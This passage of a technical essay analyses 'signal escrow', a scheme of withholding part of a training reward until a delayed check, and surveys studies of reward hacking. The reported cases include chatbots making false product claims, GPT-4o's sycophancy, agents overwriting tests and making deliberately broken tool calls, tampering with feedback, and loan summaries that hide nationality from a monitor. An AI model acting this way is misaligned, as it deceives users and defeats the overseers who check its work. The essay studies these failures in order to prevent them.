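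The hindsight results are less impressive in absolute terms, since 0.18 is a modest improvement on the 0 that a chatbot would score by persuading everyone to buy nothing. However, the maximum score is below 1 because in some scenarios no option has the required feature.

Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, and Liang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. This is probably because PPO lets the chatbot try new answers during training, so it can find ones that the reward model overrates. This matters for signal escrow, which is meant for the same kind of training.

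With Llama-3-8B on restaurants and courses, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility. The result also held with a weaker world model. PPO training reached a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when the 70B model simulated them.

These experiments test late evaluation rather than withholding part of a reward. With "partial" hindsight, the judge saw only part of the outcome but still gave the whole judgment after it, which corresponds to a withheld share of h = 1. The outcomes were simulated, so nobody had to wait for them. In the PPO version, the judgments trained a reward model that scored each new answer immediately, so no reward was pending while the policy changed.

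### The human study

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with people, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. The study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per scenario assigned to each chatbot. Participants were told which feature they needed, asked about the products, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase had the feature, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is based on those choices.

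| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a trainer who saw only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The ratings given after the outcome differ by more than a point. In the paper's first version, Liang and colleagues also report that the rate of false statements fell from 80% to 0% across the ten scenarios.

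A designer can use these ratings to estimate roughly how much reward to withhold. Under the blend rule, with the first rating as f and the second as v, the misleading chatbot gets 3.74 − 1.09h and the honest one gets 3.69 + 0.02h, so the honest one scores higher once h exceeds about 5%. But the simulated customers liked the misleading chatbot far more. With their ratings under PPO as the fast scores and the true utility as the late result, the break-even share is about 39%. Neither estimate comes from a training run with a holdback, and a policy in training could find answers with a larger lead than either of these finished chatbots had.

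The study's 200 participants saw only ten scenarios. The reported significance levels match a test that treats all the participants as independent, so it is less certain that the result would hold for other products than those levels suggest. The participants also had no money at stake. Liang and colleagues separately checked the simulated judge, also on only ten scenarios, and its preferred shop matched the majority of 30 people in all of them.

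### Effects outside the shop

A model that learns to make false claims about televisions might also become less truthful elsewhere. To test this, Liang and colleagues took models fine-tuned only on the shopping task and ran them on general benchmarks. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains invented information. In one task from TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, the model judges whether a particular use of personal information is acceptable, and its score is how closely its answers correlate with the reference answers.

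| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, summaries | TrustLLM, privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| Immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.603 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.664 |

The HaluEval columns show accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 0.50. Compared with the original model, immediate feedback lowered accuracy by 7 points on both questions and summaries, while hindsight raised it by only 1 and 2 points, so the main benefit of hindsight on HaluEval was avoiding this loss. Hindsight did improve the privacy score, which passed GPT-4's 0.634. It also did better than immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models.

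### A deployed case: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began a full rollback on 28 April because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

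The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is a fast score, like the rating at the end of the shop conversation, because users can give it before they act on the answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

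This is an early assessment by the company involved, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI also did not publish a test of whether later ratings would have prevented it. They might not have helped, because someone who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant may still be pleased a week later.

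The failure also got through several checks before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so the test shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Within two days of the full release, monitoring of usage and feedback had made the problem clear.

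### Code that passes its tests

Software offers better numbers because projects keep a public record of proposed changes, called pull requests. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one into the main code.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly compares test results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. All but 31 had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

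The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written.

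Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human developer normally could. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. Late results can also be noisy. The 68% means that maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, which is a reason to prefer the blend to full correction.

Records of everyday use support the same conclusion, but less precisely. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, of which 71% were merged. Most of the merged ones had few or no failed automatic checks. The other 29% are not all failures, because a project can decline a request for reasons unrelated to quality. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 214 of 475 merged requests changed between submission and merging, and 48% of those revisions fixed bugs, so about one merged request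 in five had a bug fixed before merging.

The closest match to a delayed outcome is what happens to code after it is merged, but there is less evidence about this. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code. Their changes to agents' code more often correct it than adapt it to new needs, while the reverse is true of human code. A trainer who treated unchanged code as confirmation would therefore favour the agents, although code can also stay unchanged because nobody uses it.

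Tests can also reject good code. In a July 2026 analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change can be too strict for other valid solutions. The maintainers' study found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked for such errors. Release or forfeit cannot correct this mistake, because if good code gets f = 0, the withheld amount hf is also 0, and there is nothing to release when the code turns out to work. The blend and full correction can still reward the code if somebody examines code that failed its tests.

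### Which failures waiting reveals

A delay helps only if a failure leaves evidence before settlement and the control event picks that evidence up.

| Failure | Example | Does waiting reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden defect | A script deletes customer records that aren't duplicates | Yes, once the records are missed and someone reports it |
| False promise | A television turns out not to have 8K resolution | Yes, when the customer uses it |
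| Harm that nobody measures | A chatbot talks a customer out of a good purchase | No, because nobody records the purchase she didn't make |
| Harm after the window closes | A program fails a year later, when its data outgrows it | No, unless the designer lengthens the window |
| Error shared by both scores | A user likes flattery today and still likes it next week | No, because the late result repeats the mistake |

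In the human study, the second rating could not reflect any harm from a chatbot wrongly discouraging a participant from buying a suitable product. Buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable, but participants who bought nothing received no new information.

Liang and colleagues show a related failure in a simulated conversation with a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't include this information. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $584 dishwasher had adjustable racks. The one trained on partial hindsight didn't claim this, but it mentioned only the $950 dishwasher and called it the only suitable one. The customer bought it, paying $180 more than necessary. The feedback in training had not covered the options that customers passed over, so hiding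 a cheaper one was unlikely to be penalized. This is a single conversation, and the paper doesn't report how often such omissions occurred.

Unrecorded failures also raise the share of the reward that a designer has to withhold. In the earlier example of release or forfeit, the exploit failed the check 80% of the time and honest work 10%, which gave a break-even share of 28%. If the check registers only half of all failures, these rates fall to 40% and 5%, and the break-even share rises to 56%. If it registers only a quarter, no share is large enough, because even when the whole reward is withheld (h = 1), the exploit earns 0.80 on average and honest work 0.78.

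If the early and late signals share an error, correcting the reward to match the late result still leaves it wrong. A different source of evidence then helps more than a longer delay. In the GPT-4o case, another survey of satisfied users would probably have missed the problem, while a test designed to detect sycophancy might have found it. A longer delay does help with harms that appear slowly, and Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after a given period of hindsight.

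### When a better immediate check is enough

One objection to all of the cases above is that a better check at the start might have caught the failure without any delay. In the simulated shop, the chatbot had read a table containing the correct answer, so a program could have compared each claim with the table and penalised the false ones immediately. The maintainers found faults in code by reading it, without waiting for it to fail in use. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy and decided to add one after the rollback.

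The objection holds when the evidence of failure already exists at the end of the rollout and a checker can feasibly examine it before the next update. In that case, a designer should improve the fast score first. But a more capable judge is not enough if it lacks the relevant facts. The same 70B model judged the shop conversations with and without hindsight, so the difference in results came from the information it had, not its ability.

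Late confirmation helps when the evidence needed to judge an action doesn't exist yet. No reviewer can observe how a program will behave under next month's traffic, or whether a customer will still be happy with a television after using it. An immediate check can only predict such outcomes, and a policy may learn to influence the prediction. Real outcomes also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, a complaint about missing customer records reveals a problem even if nobody anticipated the bug that caused it.

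Some checks fall between these cases because they need no future events but are too slow or expensive to run before every update. For example, a maintainer's review that takes two days can serve as the control event while the policy learns from the unit tests.

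## The control event and how a policy can game it

The control event determines what happens to the withheld share, so signal escrow can work no better than this check. The event could be a customer's decision to return a television, a program's first month in production, or a maintainer's review. These events reveal different failures, and a policy can learn to influence some more easily than others.

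### What makes a check trustworthy

| Control event | Example | New information | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed outcome | The customer keeps or returns the television | What happened after the rollout | Luck and other people also affect the outcome |
| Delayed test | The trainer runs a program on next month's data | Inputs that didn't exist when the policy wrote the program | The test covers only what its designer chose to measure |
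| Human audit | A maintainer reads the code | The maintainer's knowledge of the project | Audits are slow, and a persuasive output can mislead the reviewer |
| Random spot check | An auditor examines a random 5% of conversations | Which conversations the auditor picks | Most work goes unexamined |

A random spot check only selects the cases, so it needs one of the other three to judge them.

The delayed check has to draw on information that the policy lacked and the fast scorer didn't use. Running the same unit tests again after two weeks would confirm every exploit that passed them the first time. New tests help only if the policy couldn't read them while it wrote the code. Otherwise it can write code that handles only the tested cases.

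*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that more feedback from the same checker can't reveal whether a policy is exploiting that checker. The paper considers a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, and a training record that contains all prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients. If every accepted answer were correct, the verdicts would be the same, and so would the updates and the whole record, so no program that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

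The verdict should also depend on the output only through the quality of the work. A reviewer who reads the policy's own summary instead of the code fails this condition, because a better summary improves the verdict even if the code is the same. Liang and colleagues met the condition in their simulated shops by using a world model that never saw the conversation. Observed outcomes don't always meet it. A sales figure doesn't depend on how persuasively the policy described its plan, but a policy can raise the figure with a discount that merely brings next month's sales forward.

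Spot checks need to select cases at random so that the policy can't predict which ones will be checked. If the auditor always picks long conversations, the policy can learn to do honest work in those and exploit the fast scorer in short ones. None of the short conversations are then checked, whatever the average coverage across all conversations.

### What partial coverage does to the break-even share

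In the earlier example of honest work (fast score 0.8, pass rate 90%) and an exploit (1.0 and 20%), the break-even share is about 28% if the control event examines every case. Now suppose that it examines only a fraction q of the cases and that the trainer releases the withheld share in full for the rest. The expected totals under release or forfeit become:

honest work: 0.8 − 0.08hq

exploit: 1 − 0.8hq

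They are equal when hq = 0.2/0.72, so the break-even share h is 28% divided by the coverage q. At q = 25%, the break-even share is 111%, which is more than the whole reward, so forfeiture can't deter this exploit at that coverage. Even if the trainer withholds the whole reward (h = 1), the control event has to cover at least 28% of the cases. With h = 0.4, it has to cover at least 69%.

Much of the problem comes from releasing the withheld reward in full for unexamined cases. If the trainer cancels that reward instead, the break-even share at q = 25% falls from 111% to 61%. The trainer can also divide the release for confirmed cases by q to make up for the cancellations. With h = 0.4, a confirmed honest case then receives 0.32/0.25 = 1.28 at settlement. The expected totals are the same as under full coverage, so the break-even share returns to 28%. However, the standard deviation of the settlement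 for honest work rises from 0.10 to 0.53, because most honest cases now receive nothing and the rest receive 1.28.

The other option is to withhold nothing and deduct a penalty L from each case that fails an examination. Honest work then loses 0.1qL on average and the exploit loses 0.8qL. The exploit's lead is 0.2, so L must exceed 0.2/(0.7q) for honest work to score higher on average.

| Coverage q | Break-even share (unexamined cases released) | Loss needed per rejection | Honest attempts that incur it | Standard deviation it adds to honest reward |
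| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 28% | 0.29 | 1 in 10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.57 | 1 in 20 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 111% | 1.14 | 1 in 40 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 278% | 2.86 | 1 in 100 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 556% | 5.71 | 1 in 200 | 0.40 |

At 25% coverage, the loss from a rejected exploit has to be larger than the exploit's reward of 1. Withholding a share of the reward changes only how that loss is divided between the forfeited share and a further penalty. With h = 0.4, a rejected exploit forfeits 0.4 and must be penalized a further 0.73, for a total loss of 1.13. Honest work loses about 0.03 on average in every row, because larger penalties fall on fewer attempts. However, its reward becomes much noisier as coverage falls.

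### What false rejections cost honest work

The example's 10% failure rate for honest work is optimistic. In the study of SWE-bench changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. If honest work passed 68% of the time, the break-even share at full coverage would rise from 28% to 37%.

The effect is larger under a penalty. At 25% coverage, the necessary loss per rejection rises from 1.14 to 1.67, and the average loss to honest work rises from 0.03 to 0.13, about a sixth of its fast score. False rejections are also rarely random. If a reviewer tends to reject sound code in an unfamiliar style, the policy learns to avoid that style.

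A second review of rejected cases reduces wrongful penalties with little extra work, because the first reviewer accepts most honest cases. Suppose the trainer penalises a case only if two reviewers reject it, and their errors are independent. The trainer then penalises honest work in 10% of examined cases instead of 32%, and the exploit in 64% instead of 80%. The average penalty on honest work falls from 0.13 to 0.04. Real reviewers share some biases, so the actual gain would be smaller.

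### Training against imperfect checks

The break-even share compares average rewards, which can be too optimistic. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so a model that copied the hint passed the check with a wrong answer. Copying and correct work both earned a reward of 1. The exploit had no lead, so by the break-even formula any withheld share above zero should have been enough.

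The exploit still came to dominate the model's answers when nothing corrected it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The paper's theory explains how this can happen. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, and let m be the share of errors among accepted answers. That share grows whenever:

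(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + m‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative. If the directions are held fixed, it grows with m, because errors that are already common make up more of the update. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout training when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%. An escrow that starts before an exploit has spread should therefore need less correction than one that starts afterwards.

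Moya and colleagues then added audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction computes the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, removes the part that would affect how fast acceptance rises, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Since total acceptance keeps rising at the same rate, any probability that the errors lose goes to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

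This is consistent with the 111% in the table, because the exploit there has a lead in the fast score, while copying had none, and because the strength of the correction is a separate setting that, like a penalty, can exceed the reward. The experimental conditions also favored the audits, which were immediate and error-free and supplemented a checker that never rejected a correct answer.

Checkers usually make other kinds of errors too, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several. Models with about 4 billion parameters explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. A program could compute the correct features, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They trained models on either this true score or a flawed version of it, and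 every training run started from a true score of 0.731.

| Training reward | Flaw | True score after 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous reasons | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous reasons | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
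| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Reads the explanation less exactly | 0.865 |

Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs. Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The reward for the decision alone failed because nearly every answer earned the maximum, so 137 of 150 steps had no effect on the model.

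The outdated policy did little harm because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order, despite giving them the wrong scores. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this with the selection error, the probability that a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher. For a given selection error, checkers that were optimistic (scoring explanations too high on average) did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a factor of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The amount of damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency reward, it was 0.22 in the first implementation and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the second, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

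Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a checker's selection error on prepared examples before training, and leaning towards pessimism where an error is unavoidable. For signal escrow, this is a reason not to release the withheld reward in full for unexamined cases, since doing so treats every unexamined exploit as confirmed work. The reasoning is only by analogy, because none of the paper's checkers acted late. The paper also cites an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances, so pessimism can also do harm.

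### Dropping failed work or penalising it

When a check catches an exploit, the trainer can remove the rollout from training or keep it and penalise it. The best direct comparison of these options comes from a benchmark of interventions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model solved medium and hard LeetCode problems, earning a reward of 3.0 for a correct solution and 0.5 for the right format. A loophole in the environment let it define the function that ran the tests and so replace the real tests with its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO without intervention, about 79% of its evaluation answers passed the model's own tests but not the real ones.

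The monitors used to flag such answers included a perfect one, versions of it with deliberately flipped labels, a classifier that read the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge. Each monitor was used in six training runs, three that dropped flagged rollouts and three that penalized each one by 3.0.

With the perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% when flagged rollouts were penalised and 0.9% when they were dropped, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The two methods differed more with weaker monitors. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged rollouts but in only one that penalised them. At equal monitor accuracy, dropping reduced programming skill by 2.3 percentage points less than penalising did, because dropping a wrongly flagged solution only removes it from the batch, while penalising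 it trains the model to avoid it.

Dropping what the monitor flagged failed partly because it left too little data. When the monitor flagged most of a batch, the few exploits it missed dominated the update. The language-model judge caught roughly 85–95% of the exploits but was right only about half the time during training. Two of the three runs that dropped what it flagged ended in cheating. The penalty still held the exploit down, but it considerably reduced the policy's skill.

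The one penalty run that failed used a penalty too small for its monitor, which caught about 90% of exploits. A caught exploit kept the 0.5 for format and a missed one earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while an honest but wrong solution earned 0.5. On problems too hard for the model to solve honestly, cheating still had a higher expected reward. The penalty had to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33, to make cheating the worse choice. The researchers suggest 4.0, which is more than the whole reward.

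These monitors acted before the update, so a dropped rollout had no effect on the model. In signal escrow, the exploit has already received (1 − h)f by the time of the check, so dropping it then is a much weaker response. In the earlier group of two honest outputs and two exploits, forfeiture outweighed the first update's bias toward the exploits as long as the trainer only subtracted the mean. If the trainer instead drops the failed entries from the settlement group, only the two honest outputs remain. Both have a reward of 0.32, which equals the mean, so the settlement has no effect and the bias from the first update remains. Failed cases therefore have to stay in the settlement group with a reward of zero or less.

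### Cursor's real-time training

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the AI code editor company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regression. A full cycle takes about five hours. This keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce, but the team reports that the signal is still noisy and needs large batches.

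In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. A surviving edit is a small observed outcome and is harder to fake than a thumbs-up. These are the company's own figures, and the post includes no error margins or comparison with other training methods.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. According to the post, Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a broken call was therefore safer than an honest attempt, because it could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately. Cursor fixed this by keeping such calls in the data as negative examples.

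Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Cursor doesn't explain the change in its post.

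Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier for the trainer but also harder for the model to do undetected, because people who need working code notice when it doesn't work. This is plausible for failures that users see quickly. At the time of the post, Composer received feedback within an hour of most edits. The team expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result.

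### Four ways to game an escrow

The policy can learn each of the following behaviours without any information about the escrow. A behaviour becomes more common if the policy occasionally tries it and it raises the average reward.

A policy can influence the check instead of improving the work. Developers can train a detector for such influence and penalise whatever it finds, but the policy can then learn to evade the detector. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could move them. Agents trained by standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose reward bypassed the blocks. The researchers then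 trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it had never seen. An agent trained against that detector tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so undetected.

Their own remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the supervisor judges. At each step the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them, the supervisor scores the other, and only the scored action enters the update. Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to whatever score the supervisor gives. Its average contribution to the update is then:

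E[c] × E[gradient of log π(scored action)] = 0

The second factor is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. Policy-gradient agents trained this way tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent whose reward bypassed the blocks, and earned 13.7. Agents that received the same approval for the action they took tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. Approval for single actions therefore accounts for most of the improvement over standard training, and decoupling accounts for the rest. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, which is a better supervisor than most designers have. The proof also requires tampering to shift all scores equally.

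Decoupling works only when the control event is a judgment that can be made without carrying out the action. An auditor can review a program before it runs, for example, but a customer has to buy a television before she can return it. When the control event is an observed outcome, the designer has to prevent the policy from altering the evidence, for instance by taking sales figures from the company's accounts rather than the agent's report.

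A policy can also postpone the failure until after the observation window. Forfeiture discourages exploits that fail early, so training strengthens those that fail late. If half of the exploit's failures in the running example move past the window, its pass rate rises from 20% to 60% and the break-even share from 28% to 63%. A longer window helps but adds delay. Another safeguard, which adds less delay overall, is to keep a small random sample of entries open for much longer. The trainer can use the sample to estimate how many failures the normal window misses, and can penalise those it finds.

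A third way to game the control event is to keep the case from resolving, as Cursor's broken tool calls illustrate. Suppose that a hard task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt averages −0.6, while an attempt that drops out of the data gets 0. An escrow creates the same incentive if entries that lapse unresolved are treated better than entries that fail. The remedy is to treat an entry as failed when the policy's own output prevented the check, and to treat it neutrally when something else did, such as a customer moving away. If the trainer can't tell the causes apart, it can compare lapse rates across versions of the policy, since a rise while the tasks stay the same is a warning sign that the policy is preventing checks.

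Finally, a policy can avoid work that anyone can check, as Composer did by asking questions. Harsh settlement rules make this worse. With h = 0.4, an honest attempt at a hard task with a fast score of 0.8 and a pass rate of 30% earns 0.58 on average under release or forfeit. A penalty of 1 for each failure lowers this to −0.12, so the policy does better by declining the task for a reward of 0. A designer who raises penalties to make up for low coverage should therefore also score the decision to decline. An auditor can review a sample of the questions to judge whether they were necessary, and the trainer can track the share of tasks that the policy attempts.

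### The objection that the policy will steer the outcome

All of these remedies assume that a later outcome is a better guide than an early score. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), objects that rewarding outcomes also teaches a policy to bring them about by whatever means work, including ones that nobody would approve of or notice. Its main concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. An early step may look harmless but undermine the check on a later one.

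Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), doesn't credit an action with the rewards of later steps. Each action earns only r₀ + A₀, where r₀ is its immediate reward and A₀ is an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer rewards each sensible step towards a distant goal, but it gains nothing from a step whose benefit the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad step look good.

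The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on the researchers' own hidden tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

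In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that almost never triggered the monitor but conveyed nationality through their tone, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Under MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

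The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. The agent could obstruct a camera with a second block and then collect the reward twice. It learned to do this only when it was trained to look more than one step ahead.

In the variant of the loan experiment most relevant to signal escrow, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training but replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with an outcome. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and its success served as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. An escrow that settles on outcomes has the same structure, with the summary as the rollout and the result of the decision as v. Careful credit assignment isn't enough to prevent the steering, since one-step training had already ensured that the model wasn't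 cooperating with its own later actions.

Late outcomes are still the better choice in many cases, despite the objection. The false claims in Liang and colleagues' shops need only a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks such as telling users what they want to hear. They propose better oversight for those hacks, and argue that this will be safer than hindsight feedback for future systems that surpass humans. But overseers would have to recognise the hack from the output alone, which Liang and colleagues' judge could not do.

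Training with MONA also earns less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because it gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

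Performance may suffer more when the approval comes from a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera. In the original released data, ordinary training ended with the agent cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath used classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or to cheating behaviour, and trained agents on the difference. The best of these agents never cheated, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned the task yet. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it.

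Signal escrow can gain part of MONA's protection by settling on a judgement of the work instead of its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to be slow and expensive, and mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources, provided that nobody uses the observed consequences of the action. A maintainer's code review meets this condition, but a sales figure doesn't. A designer who settles on reviews gives up the evidence that emerges only later. Outcomes are the better basis for settlement where the policy has little power over them and reviewers are easy to mislead. A slow review is safer where an agent can act on the world in ways that its overseers can't follow.

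## How long to observe before settling

An outcome has no natural end. A program that has run for ten days without trouble may fail on the eleventh, so the designer has to choose an observation window w, the time between the rollout and its settlement. If the window is short, the trainer releases the withheld reward for work whose failure hasn't shown yet. If it is long, more of the verdicts are correct, but the trainer gets them when the policy that produced the work is out of date. Han and colleagues largely avoided this choice in FutureWorld by asking only questions that resolve within a day, but few designers can pick their tasks that way.

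### The revelation curve

Let F(w) be the share of all eventual failures that have shown by time w. The simplest assumption is that every hidden failure has the same chance of showing on each new day. The delays then follow an exponential distribution with mean τ:

F(w) = 1 − e^(−w/τ)

If failures take 10 days to appear on average, 63% appear by day 10 and 95% by day 30, with fewer new failures each day than the day before.

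A window that reveals only some failures has the same effect as partial coverage. If honest work and exploits fail on the same schedule, the break-even share in the earlier example becomes 28% divided by F(w), the fraction of failures revealed within the window. With 40% of the reward withheld, the window must reveal 69% of failures, which takes about 12 days.

### A simple optimum

Suppose that a share π of rollouts contains a hidden failure (π is a probability here, not the policy). Each failure that the window misses costs L, and each day of waiting costs c per rollout, with both amounts in units of reward. The expected cost per rollout is:

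cost(w) = Lπe^(−w/τ) + cw

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as the failures it reveals save more than c. The best window is the point where the two are equal:

(Lπ/τ)e^(−w/τ) = c, which gives w = τ ln(Lπ/(cτ))

With the illustrative values L = 10, π = 0.1, τ = 10 days and c = 0.02 a day, the best window is 10 × ln 5, or about 16 days, which catches 80% of failures.

| Window | Failures shown | Cost of missed failures | Cost of waiting | Total | Break-even share |
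| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 39% | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 10 days | 63% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 44% |
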